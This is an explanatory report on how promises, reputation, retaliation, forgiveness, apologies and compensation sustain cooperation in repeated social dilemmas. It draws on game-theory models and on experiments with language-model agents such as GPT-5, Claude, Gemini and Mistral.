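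In the weakest-link game, it matters a lot who writes the promise. The game resembles the Stag Hunt, because each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke 83% of the promises they were assigned, always without harm to the group, because most of the assigned efforts didn't match what the others had announced. When Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote their own announcements, they kept every one and earned the maximum of 5 in every round. The newer results also fit the theory fairly well, since GPT-5.2 and Claude both kept their word most often in this game. But GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.62, so keeping promises wasn't enough to reach the best outcome.

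Different starting points may explain much of the remaining contrast. Two of the small models alternated so regularly that anything that steadied them on cooperation could help a lot. GPT-5.2, by contrast, already ordered the expensive dish consistently in the Diner's Dilemma, whatever the agents had announced. The July study had no version without announcements, so it can't show whether they made cooperation more or less likely. Exchanging messages may well raise cooperation overall even if many of the messages are unreliable.

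### What a reputation has to record

In these experiments, an agent that broke its word risked at most a reaction from the same partners in later rounds. Krellner and Han studied promises made when everyone else is watching too. They simulated a population of 100 players who meet at random and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by b. Before each game, both players can offer to promise cooperation, and the promise counts only if both offer it. Krellner and Han call this a joint commitment, although only the players' reputations support it. Making the commitment also lowers a player's payoff.

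The strategy that did best at moderate benefits offers a joint promise only to a partner it considers good. It cooperates if the partner offers one too, and otherwise defects. Observers think well of a player who cooperates after a joint promise and badly of one who defects after it. If the players made no joint promise, observers draw no conclusion from what they do.

A reputation therefore has to record that both players promised, and whether each then cooperated. A record of actions alone leads to disputes. If A defects against B because A thinks B is a cheat, an observer who thinks well of B will then think badly of A, so the disagreement about B spreads to A. In Krellner and Han's model, A can instead decline to make the promise and keep its good reputation. The reputation systems that Tewolde and colleagues tested showed agents what a partner had done but not what it had promised, which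 may be one reason the systems achieved so little.

A record of honesty alone isn't enough either. When Claude and GPT agents dined together in the July experiment by Shi and colleagues, they soon truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, but each still earned 2 instead of 3. Under Krellner and Han's rules, neither would have gained a good reputation this way, because neither had promised to cooperate.

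How much a player gains by cheating depends on how many others still trust it. If b is 5.5 and making a joint promise reduces each player's payoff by 1, two honest players who trust each other earn 3.5 each, while a faker who makes the promise and then defects earns 4.5. But if each observer misreads 1% of actions, only about 1% of honest players trust a known faker at any time, so it earns less than 0.05 on average when it meets an honest player.

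Krellner and Han started their simulations with a population that never promised or cooperated, and let players copy strategies that earned more. With a 1% error rate, players usually cooperated more than 70% of the time if the benefit of cooperation exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and promising. In the dataset dilemma, the benefit is 2 and cooperating costs 1, so a joint promise would have to cost less than 1 to meet that condition.

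Cooperation became somewhat less common when the benefit, b, was very large. Cautious players occasionally misjudge an honest partner and miss the benefit of cooperating, so they lose more when b is high. Players who trust everyone then do better and spread, until there are enough of them for fakers to exploit.

The model depends on everyone knowing, without error, which players made a joint promise. That may be realistic for a public register of agents, but less so for private messages between them. Newcomers also start with a good reputation, so an owner could create new agents and use each one to cheat once.

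A player who has lost everyone's trust may have no way to earn it back, because observers judge only what players do after a joint promise, and nobody will make one with a player they distrust. With 50 observers who each misread 5% of actions, a single breach has about an 8% chance of leaving a player in this position. Such a player can show that it has changed and regain trust only if the population includes someone who makes promises with everybody, even though fakers exploit these trusting players.

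## Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated play

When two agents meet repeatedly, the victim of a defection can punish it in a later round, without needing observers. A good response has to leave the defector worse off than if it had cooperated, but it also has to let the two return to cooperation. In the dataset dilemma they earn 4 between them when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do, so each round of punishment reduces their combined payoff by 1 or 2.

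### The harshest threat

A player using Grim, the harshest strategy, cooperates until the other side defects and then defects for the rest of the game, as in the first example of repeated play. Grim deters defection when w is at least 1/2, because B gains 1 once by defecting and then loses at least 1 in every later round.

The comparison is the same in every round, so B can't gain by waiting for a better moment either. The threat is also credible, since permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) traces the general result to Friedman (1971). If a deal gives every player more than some equilibrium of the single round, the threat of reverting to that equilibrium can sustain the deal, as long as the players care enough about future rounds.

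Grim works badly when agents make mistakes. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong, one of the two agents will make a mistake about once every 50 rounds. Two Grim players therefore cooperate for about 50 rounds on average and then defect until the game ends.

### One slip, followed round by round

Milder strategies differ in how they recover. Suppose both agents use the same strategy, and in round 1 B means to cooperate but defects by mistake. The table shows what follows if there are no further mistakes, with A's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

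| Both agents use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | C, D | D, C | D, D | D, D |
| Tit for tat | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Contrite tit for tat | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Forgiver | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Forgiver, taking turns | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

Tit for tat copies the other side's last action, so one mistake leads to the alternating feud described earlier, in which each agent averages 1.5 a round. A second mistake may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the payoff table, so the average is again (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5. A lower error rate makes each phase last longer but doesn't change this long-run average. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026)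 credits Molander (1985) with showing that tit for tat breaks down at any error rate, however small.

Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with some probability g, which can't be too high. Cooperating costs B 1 in the current round, whatever A does. It also raises A's chance of cooperating in the next round from g to 1, and A's cooperation is worth 2 to B. B therefore has reason to cooperate if

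2w(1 − g) ≥ 1, which means g ≤ 1 − 1/(2w).

At w = 0.9, A can forgive up to 4/9 of defections. The limit rises towards 1/2 as w approaches 1, and falls to zero as w drops to 1/2.

After a slip, each victim in turn has a chance g of forgiving and ending the feud, so the average number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g. The generous player in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which ran tournaments with language models, forgives 10% of defections. Two such players would retaliate nine times on average after a slip, or twice if they forgave a third of defections. With errors in 1% of actions, their long-run average payoff would be about 1.92 per round if they forgave 10% of defections and 1.97 if they forgave a third.

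Under contrite tit for tat, which doesn't rely on chance, a player who defects without provocation must cooperate for one round and not retaliate if the other side defects in that round. B knows that its slip was unprovoked, so it lets A retaliate once, and then both cooperate. This fails if A misreads a clean file as a bad one. A then retaliates for something B never did, B takes this for an unprovoked defection, and they start a feud in which each believes it is in the right.

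Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. After the slip, A switches to defecting, and B, which got 3 from its mistake, defects again. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperating after one round of mutual defection. That round is slightly too weak a punishment to deter deliberate defection. If B defects on purpose, it gains 1 and then gets 1 instead of 2 in the next round, an expected loss of w. For any w below 1, B comes out ahead by 1 − w. If mutual cooperation were worth a little more than 2, the strategy could deter B in a long enough game.

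Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, studied populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. They asked which strategies can resist invasion by any mixture of others, up to some fixed share of the population, when mistakes are rare and players are very patient. Every strategy that never forgives failed this test, including grim and permanent defection, while win-stay, lose-shift passed. The dataset dilemma has borderline payoffs, so it is probably not the clearest place to see this advantage.

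Forgiver retaliates once and then cooperates again, whatever the other side has done. When both agents act at the same moment, this produces the same feud as tit for tat, because B defects in response to A's retaliation just as A returns to cooperation. When the agents take turns, B sees A's retaliation before its next move, so both defect in round 2 and cooperate in round 3. Neither tit for tat nor win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a slip when agents take turns. Agents that swap requests and replies are closer to taking turns than to acting at the same moment.

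Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 26 simple strategies that took turns and made errors in 5% of moves, starting from 10,000 random populations. With the same payoffs as in the dataset dilemma, 33% of the populations ended in a cooperative mixture led by Forgiver, 52% in Grim and 15% in permanent defection. When they raised the benefit of a partner's cooperation from 2 to 3, the share led by Forgiver rose to 77%. A player who forgives gives up the same amount in both cases, but has more to regain when the benefit is higher.

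### Wiping the slate clean

Agents that can talk after a defection may undermine their own threats. Suppose w is 0.9, A plays Grim, and B has just defected. If A carries out the punishment, each can expect 10 from the rest of the game. If they agree to start again, each can expect 20. Both prefer the fresh start, and if B foresees this, the threat of punishment is empty, because B can defect, propose a fresh start and defect again.

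Economists call this the renegotiation problem. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) uses a standard test for it. A plan passes if it never leads to a situation that both sides would gladly exchange for another in the same plan. Grim fails because both would exchange 10 for 20. Tit for tat also fails because the feud after B's defection is worth 15.8 to A and 14.2 to B, both less than 20.

In 1989 Eric van Damme, and separately Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, showed that a different kind of punishment passes the test. The defector does penance. In the dataset dilemma the plan is:

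1. Both agents cooperate until one of them defects.
2. If B defected, B cooperates in the next round while A defects.
3. Both then cooperate again. If B refused to do its penance, it owes the penance in the following round instead.

The same rules apply to A if A was the one who defected. Three calculations show that neither agent gains by departing from the plan:

- B gains 1 by defecting in the first place, but then gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. The expected loss is 2w, so defecting doesn't pay if w is at least 1/2.
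- B gets 1 instead of 0 by refusing to do penance, but it then faces the penance in the next round, where it gets 0 instead of 2. This also doesn't pay if w is at least 1/2.
- A gets 3 by carrying out the punishment and 2 by letting B off, and the later rounds are the same either way. A therefore prefers to punish.

With w at 0.9, the penance and everything after it are worth 21 to A and 18 to B, while returning to cooperation immediately would be worth 20 to each. B would therefore prefer to skip the penance, but A would not agree. Grim, by contrast, hurts the victim as much as the offender, which is why the victim is so willing to end the punishment. After a slip, contrite tit for tat produces the same sequence of moves as penance. In Farrell and Maskin's general version, each player has a punishment phase that may last several rounds.

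Penance has drawbacks. If only A can inspect the files, A has a reason to call a clean file bad, because A earns more during B's penance than during ordinary cooperation. The two must also agree on who defected first, or each may wait for the other to make amends. And the penance round lowers their combined payoff by 1, a loss that a direct payment from B to A could avoid.

### Mistake or betrayal?

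Whether A should treat a bad file as a mistake depends on how likely B was to mean well and how often things go wrong. Let p be the probability, before A sees the file, that B means to cooperate, and let ε be the chance that an action turns into its opposite. After a bad file, Bayes' rule gives the probability that B meant to cooperate:

pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

Suppose that 5% of actions go wrong. If A was 98% sure beforehand that B meant to cooperate, the probability that a bad file was a mistake is 72%. If A was only 90% sure, it is 32%. Mahadew and Shock show that a mistake is the more likely explanation only if A's prior confidence, p, is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. That threshold is 95% here. If only 1% of actions went wrong, it would be 99%, so a bad file is more likely to be deliberate when the software is more reliable.

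A second bad file in a row changes the picture. If B either means to cooperate throughout or means to defect throughout, the 72% falls to about 12%. To judge a longer record, Mahadew and Shock derive the largest number of defections in h rounds that a player should put down to noise:

½ × [h + ln(pʰ/(1 − pʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)], rounded down

Here pʰ is the chance that B means to cooperate in all h rounds, and the alternative is that B is hostile. With five rounds, p at 95%, and errors in 5% of actions, the answer is two. But a partner who knew A followed this rule could defect on purpose in two rounds out of five and average 2.4 a round, as long as A kept cooperating.

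If both agents follow a plan under which defecting never pays, A can be sure that any bad file is a mistake. A still has to retaliate some of the time, because B would have reason to cheat if A never retaliated. A message from B explaining the fault might help, though a cheat could send the same message.

Mahadew and Shock also tested learning agents that infer the partner's intentions in this way against simpler ones that treat every action as deliberate. The agents played 5,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs for each error rate. Against tit for tat, inferring intentions helped for most error rates, but the advantage disappeared by 25%. When two inferring agents played each other, they cooperated more than the simpler agents at an error rate of 5% and about equally at 10%. At 15%, they both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds and earned less than the simpler agents. A run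 of accidents could convince one agent that the other was hostile, and it then defected on purpose, which gave the other good evidence of hostility. The agents knew the exact error rate, which two agents from different companies usually would not.

People seem to handle this fairly well without doing the calculation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had volunteers play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a player's choice was sometimes switched to the opposite. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many also tried to return to cooperation after punishing. According to Dal Bó and Pujals, this and other experiments gave little support to win-stay, lose-shift, which their own theory favours. Leniency depends on partners not abusing it. In the dataset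 dilemma, a partner who defected every other round would earn 2.5 a round against an agent that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

### How language models respond

Early evidence on whether language models forgive a defection is mixed. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round. This earned it more points than forgiving would have, because the program never retaliated. With payoffs of 10 for a lone defector and 8 each for mutual cooperation, GPT-4 collected 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving at once. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. They took the idea from research on people,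 who also became more forgiving when they knew that the other player could make mistakes.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people and rarely retaliated if the opponent defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate. In the paper's 2024 version, the opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness could influence them, and defecting was always more profitable. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to forgive, but the experiment can't show whether forgiveness would have restored cooperation.

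Later researchers looked at the strategy itself. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described each possible result of the previous round to a model and asked what it would do next, 50 times for each result. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed after a defection, and their answers make it possible to calculate how long two copies of the same model would take to recover from one slip:

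| Model | Closest strategy | Rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | Generous tit for tat, forgiving 26% | About 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Roughly win-stay, lose-shift | 9 or 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Never (they alternate) |
| GPT-4o | Grim | Never (both defect) |

The calculation assumes no further mistakes and a memory of only one round. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds instead, GPT-5 came closer to contrition. It would cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited the other player in the round before, which would end a cycle of retaliation that its own mistake had started.

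These strategies change with the prompt. Llama switched to Grim when the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round. Adding one sentence that told the models to maximise their own points made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost every time. An agent deployed with a similar instruction may be much less forgiving than the neutral test suggests.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured how often 25 models cooperated after their opponent cooperated and after their opponent defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 83.6% and 0.3% of the time. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case. Affonso thinks that forgiveness rates of 4% to 9%, typical of the Claude models, prevent permanent feuds, and calls the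 Gemini 3 models grudge-holders. But an agent that forgave each defection with a probability of 4.5% would retaliate about 21 times on average before a feud with a copy of itself ended, so in a ten-round game this rate is hardly better than never forgiving.

The rates may understate how readily the models forgive a single defection, because they pool many games and opponents, including programs that always defect, which the models have little reason to forgive. They also conflict with the generous play that Pal and colleagues found, since Llama 3.3 cooperated after only 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because Affonso's models knew how many rounds there would be and the prompts in the two studies differed in other ways.

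When models know which round is the last, their choices in that round also show which of them cooperate only while the other side can still retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

None of these tests included random mistakes, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did. Four models wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. Populations of 12 players then used these strategies, and the more successful kinds spread until one had taken over. When all three kinds started in equal numbers, the aggressive strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the basic prompt took over in 2% of runs without mistakes and 24% of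 runs when 10% of actions came out wrong. Mistakes helped the aggressive strategies in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, although in nine of them these strategies still took over in less than a third of runs, the share expected by chance. The cooperative strategies evidently rewarded reliable partners better than they handled accidents.

One reason a model fails to recover may be that it misjudges its partner. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model through 250 games of 30 rounds each. After each sentence of its written reasoning, they measured which kind of opponent it thought it was facing. Against tit for tat, the model misidentified its opponent at the end of almost half of the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for a player who always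 defects, and it kept retaliating. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier.

Part of the difficulty is that the model had access to only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, a partner that always defects looks the same as one that plays tit for tat. The only way to distinguish them is to cooperate and see what happens. In the dataset dilemma with w at 0.9, cooperating for two rounds lowers the agent's payoff by 1.9 if the partner always defects. If the partner plays tit for tat, cooperating from now on raises the agent's total payoff by 8. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit for tat is above about 19%. An agent that has become certain its partner will always defect won't try it, so it won't find out if it is wrong.

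The partner that defected can also make the first move to restore cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language-model agent and an opponent each chose how much of a product to sell, and larger quantities lowered the price for both. Each had settled on 3.75 units. The experimenters then made the opponent sell 5.625, and the agent retaliated by selling 5. In the next round they cut the opponent's quantity to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. By the game's profit formula, the agent earned 32.8 in that round instead of the usual 28.1, while the opponent earned 21.9. The opponent had in effect made amends by accepting a lower profit, without apologizing, and the agent resumed cooperating. This was a single demonstration, and the experimenters chose the opponent's moves.

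## Apology and compensation within an agreement

Two agents can agree in advance on what a defector will pay. The agreement may set a breach payment, for a defection that ends the agreement, and an apology payment, which the defector makes so that the agreement continues. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) modelled both payments in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* and asked which ways of using them would spread through a population.

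### From proposal to breach

In the model, 100 players meet in random pairs and play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main runs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2, so the game is the dataset dilemma with 1 subtracted from every payoff. (The examples below keep the original payoffs, which doesn't affect any comparison.) After each round there is a 90% chance of another. A pair goes through these steps:

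1. Before the first round, either player can propose that both cooperate in every round. Proposing costs 0.25, which the players share if both propose.
2. The other player accepts or refuses. Some players propose agreements, some only accept them and some always refuse.
3. While the agreement lasts, each player cooperates or defects as its strategy dictates, but sometimes does the opposite by mistake.
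4. If a player defects, on purpose or by mistake, it pays the other 4 and the agreement ends.
5. Without an agreement, or after one has ended, each player always cooperates, always defects, plays tit for tat or plays the reverse of tit for tat. In some versions players can also leave the game, which is worth as much to them as mutual defection.

Afterwards, players tend to copy strategies that earned more than their own.

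The breach payment outweighs the temptation to defect. A player who defects on purpose gets 3 − 4 = −1 in that round instead of 2, and also loses the agreement. But honest players make mistakes, and if each errs in 10% of rounds, both cooperate in only 81% of them. An agreement between two honest players then lasts 3.7 rounds on average, out of an expected ten.

Before adding apologies, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues examined how successful players act after an agreement is broken. For most error rates, the best strategy proposes an agreement, keeps it, and defects in every remaining round if it ends. The paper's supplement reports that when 10% of actions went wrong and everyone kept playing after a breach, the population spent 38% of its time with this strategy and 11% with the strategy that refuses every agreement and always defects.

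Players who could choose between leaving and retaliating still did best by retaliating, because leaving earns 1 a round and defecting always earns at least that. Tit for tat was the leading strategy at low error rates when players could not make agreements, but it lost ground to permanent defection when agreements were possible.

Even with all this retaliation, players cooperated about 60% of the time, more than they did without agreements. The threat of retaliation makes agreements worth keeping, much as Grim deters defection in ordinary repeated play. Like Grim, though, retaliation does badly when players make mistakes. With errors in 10% of actions, two retaliators can each expect a payoff of about 14 from the whole game, before the set-up cost, compared with 19 if their agreement survived every mistake.

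### What an apology has to cost

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a defector pay the other player an amount γ to keep the agreement alive. In the first version of this model, everyone who apologises pays the same amount, and forgiveness is automatic. The agreement continues if the defector pays and ends otherwise.

Suppose that A cooperates, while B defects and apologises. The table shows what each gets from the round:

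| Apology payment | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B each get 2 per round if both cooperate, or 20 over an expected ten rounds. If B pays A 0.5 with each apology, B does better by defecting and apologising in every round. It would collect 25 over the ten rounds and leave A with 5. If the payment is 2, B would collect only 10 this way, so it has no reason to do it.

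To deter B, the payment has to exceed the 1 that B saves by not cooperating, as in the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. A payment of 2 makes up A's whole loss, so anything between 1 and 2 deters B but leaves A worse off than if B had cooperated.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues derive the threshold by comparing an honest proposer, H, with a fake one, F, which defects and apologises in every round. Let π(X, Y) be what a player using X earns against Y. H is "risk-dominant" over F if it does better against a partner who is equally likely to be either:

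π(H, H) + π(H, F) > π(F, F) + π(F, H)

If b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation and c is the cost of cooperating, and nobody makes mistakes, this becomes

(b − c) + (γ − c) > 0 + (b − γ), which means γ > c.

The set-up cost cancels out because both kinds of player propose. A fake that only accepts other players' proposals avoids that cost, which raises the threshold to c + 3ε/4, where ε is the set-up cost, or about 1.19 with the numbers above. This formula counts the whole set-up cost in a single round. Spreading it over ten rounds would give a threshold of about 1.02.

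The simulations match the calculation. When the apology payment was above 1, the most successful players were those who proposed agreements, kept them, apologised for their mistakes and accepted apologies. Players also cooperated much more than with retaliation alone. When the payment was below 1, fakes took over, and players cooperated less than with retaliation alone.

Apologisers did best when the apology payment was between the cost of cooperating, 1, and the breach payment, 4. The upper limit is less strict than the lower one. With errors in 10% of actions, apologisers remained the leading group until the payment reached about 7. If the payment is 5, an apologiser who meets a player that never apologises pays 5 for each of its own mistakes and receives only 4 for each of the other's, so it falls behind. But two apologisers who meet can expect 19 each, compared with 14 for two retaliators,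 and this makes up for the loss until the payment becomes too large.

Free apologies changed little, because in this model they are the same as forgiveness without an apology. Forgivers did better than retaliators only when the benefit of cooperation was at least about three times its cost. In the dataset dilemma the benefit is twice the cost, and at ratios that low, players did worse the more often they forgave.

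In another version, players chose how much to pay in apology and how much to demand before forgiving. Those who demanded more than they would pay always did badly, presumably because two such players reject each other's apologies. The payments that survived were in roughly the same range as before, so the players didn't need an outside authority to set the amount. *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, a short paper by the same team, reports that when groups could expel a defector from a public goods game, cooperators preferred not to expel anyone for long unless doing so cost very little and defectors paid no fines.

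The model assumes that both players see every action correctly, which makes the payment easier to set than it would be in practice. If A notices only half of B's bad files, the payment, like any other penalty, has to exceed 2. But any payment above 2 makes a bad file with an apology worth more to A than a clean file. If A inspects the files itself, it has the same reason to reject good ones that a victim has when owed penance.

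### Costly or hard to fake

An apology payment can also help the victim judge whether the offender is honest. Words alone can't, because a cheat can say sorry as easily as an honest agent. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* summarises a costly-signalling model of this problem from Ohtsubo and Watanabe's *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?* (2009). In the model, an honest offender gains a long relationship by being forgiven and a cheat gains little, so a large enough payment is worthwhile only for the honest one.

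In the dataset dilemma, suppose that A will defect for the rest of the game unless B apologises, and that the chance of another round is always 0.9. Forgiveness is worth 9 to an honest B, which can expect nine more rounds at 2 instead of 1. If B always defects, forgiveness is worth 1.8, a 0.9 chance of gaining 2 in the next round before it has to apologise again. An apology that lowers B's payoff by between 1.8 and 9 therefore shows that B is honest.

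This is a stricter test than the threshold of 1. If the payment is 1.5, B would earn more by being honest than by cheating and apologising, so a B that can choose freely will be honest. But a B that is going to defect anyway, perhaps because of how its developers trained it, would still do better by apologising than by not apologising, so a payment of 1.5 would not identify it.

*Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) uses such a theory to predict that apologies will be more frequent early in relationships, in long relationships and between well-matched partners. Forgiveness is worth most in long and well-matched partnerships, as with the honest B above.

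An apology can also convince if it is hard to fake. In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) model guilt among players who face the same payoffs as in the dataset dilemma and sometimes defect by mistake. Guilt-prone players behave like Grim, except that they apologise for defecting and go back to cooperating with anyone who apologises to them. Fakers always defect and always apologise, but their apologies convince a partner only with probability p.

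A simplified version without mistakes shows how cost and detection can replace each other. Let k be the cost of an apology, and V what a faker expects from the game while its partner still trusts it. If the partner sees through an apology, both defect from then on. Then

V = 3 − k + w[pV + (1 − p)/(1 − w)]

Two honest players get 20 each when w, the chance of another round, is 0.9. To keep V from exceeding 20, k must be at least 1 if fake apologies always work, which matches the threshold in the 2015 model. The minimum k falls to 0.55 if partners detect 5% of fakes and to 0.1 if they detect 10%. A small chance of detection lowers it this much because a faker risks detection after every defection.

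Rosenstock and O'Connor simulated populations with a 95% chance of another round, starting from many different mixtures of strategies. When fake apologies succeeded 95% of the time, guilt-prone players took over from the largest share of starting points if an apology cost 0.4. When fakes succeeded 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When they succeeded less often than that, any cost made guilt-prone players less likely to take over. In this model the cost of an apology is lost, so honest players waste something each time they apologize for a mistake. A payment to the victim avoids this waste because the money stays within the pair.

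Software agents can't show remorse by blushing, as people do, but they may have better evidence that a failure was accidental. If A could check a tamper-proof record showing that a fault cut B's file short, B would owe little or no compensation, because an agent that betrayed its partner on purpose couldn't produce such a record.

People often forgive for less than these models require. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* cites an experiment in which players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma were more likely to resume cooperating with a partner who apologised after betraying them. But in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late, and found that an apology could backfire depending on how the company made it.

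### Language models that apologise

In *From Apology to Action* (November 2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues studied what language models do after they apologise. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, pairing each model with a copy of itself. The researchers told both agents that a round had ended in one of the four possible ways, though the agents hadn't played it. Each agent decided whether to apologise for that round, with a message of up to 30 words and a reason chosen from a list. Each then saw the other's message and chose whether to cooperate in the next and final round.

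The prompts gave the results as penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the basic version, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. A "mild" version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8. A "harsh" version did the same and raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

The study has 8,640 records of paired decisions. Apologies were free in 8,160 of them, and in most of these the agents also read about an earlier round and who had apologised after it. The table shows how often agents cooperated after one of them had defected and made a free apology:

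| | Agent, after its lone defection | Its partner | Agent, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that cooperation would follow. When it didn't apologise for a lone defection, it cooperated only 41% of the time, and its partner 46%. But after mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 94% of the time when it hadn't apologised, about twice as often as when it had. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for nearly every defection, so their behaviour with and without an apology can't be usefully compared.

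These differences don't show that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. The agents decided for themselves when to apologise, and whatever led Claude to apologise in some cases may also have led it to cooperate. Measuring the effect would have required assigning apologies at random.

In Gemini's case, the defector nearly always went back to cooperating, while its partner defected more than half the time. This looks like a failure to forgive, but it could also be the first step of a recovery, like the single retaliation that contrite tit for tat allows. One exploited Gemini agent warned that it would have to switch to defecting if the other kept defecting, and in the same message proposed that both cooperate next time. A single further choice can't show whether Gemini's partners were retaliating once or had stopped cooperating for good.

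The models also differed in when they apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologised unless they had defected. Mistral apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it. In the 30 such cases where the agents had no information about earlier rounds, both agents apologised and then both defected.

After a lone defection, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. This could cause trouble in a longer game, because an agent that stops apologising when its apologies aren't returned may seem to have lost its good intentions.

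The models' stated reasons did little to predict their behavior. In the runs with an earlier round, Claude and Mistral both sometimes chose "repair trust" as their reason after a lone defection. Both agents then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's cases and 23% of Mistral's.

Some of the broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, but in a few messages Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A. An agent that follows such a proposal keeps its word even though it defects. Ufeoshi and colleagues give examples of these messages but don't count them, so it's unclear how much of the pattern they explain.

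### Language models that pay

In the remaining 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty. Agents offered this compensation only after they had defected. The table covers the 30 cases per model in which the agent had been the lone defector:

| | Cases with a payment | Average payment | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
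| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

The strongest evidence for compensation comes from Gemini. When it paid, both agents cooperated all eight times. When it apologised without paying, it cooperated all 22 times, but its partner did so only four times. If the partners would otherwise have retaliated once, the payment may have replaced that retaliation. The evidence is still weak, because there were only eight cases with payment and Gemini chose when to pay.

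With Claude, by contrast, both agents cooperated less often when there was a payment, in 3 of 14 cases compared with 9 of 16 without one. Mistral was the only model that also paid after mutual defection. It paid an average of 2 points, and both agents cooperated in 8 of those 30 cases.

Under the 2015 model, these payments should have been larger than what an agent saves by defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 points in the basic and mild versions and 5 in the harsh version. Averaged over the three versions, the payments ranged from 3.5 to 5.0, which would be enough in the first two but not in the third. After apologies, Claude and Mistral cooperated least in the harsh version. This fits the model only loosely, because the figure for cooperation after apologies includes apologies without payments, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated almost every time in all three versions.

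A more basic difference is that the payments in the experiment never took effect. The researchers showed the agents the adjusted penalties but did not apply them, and no agent had to apologise a second time. In the model, the payment deters cheating because a cheat has to pay again after each new defection. An agent can't recover a payment it has already made, whatever it does next, so in a final round it would still do better by defecting. The prompts described the game as repeated, so the results are best taken as evidence of how these models act when they expect to meet again.

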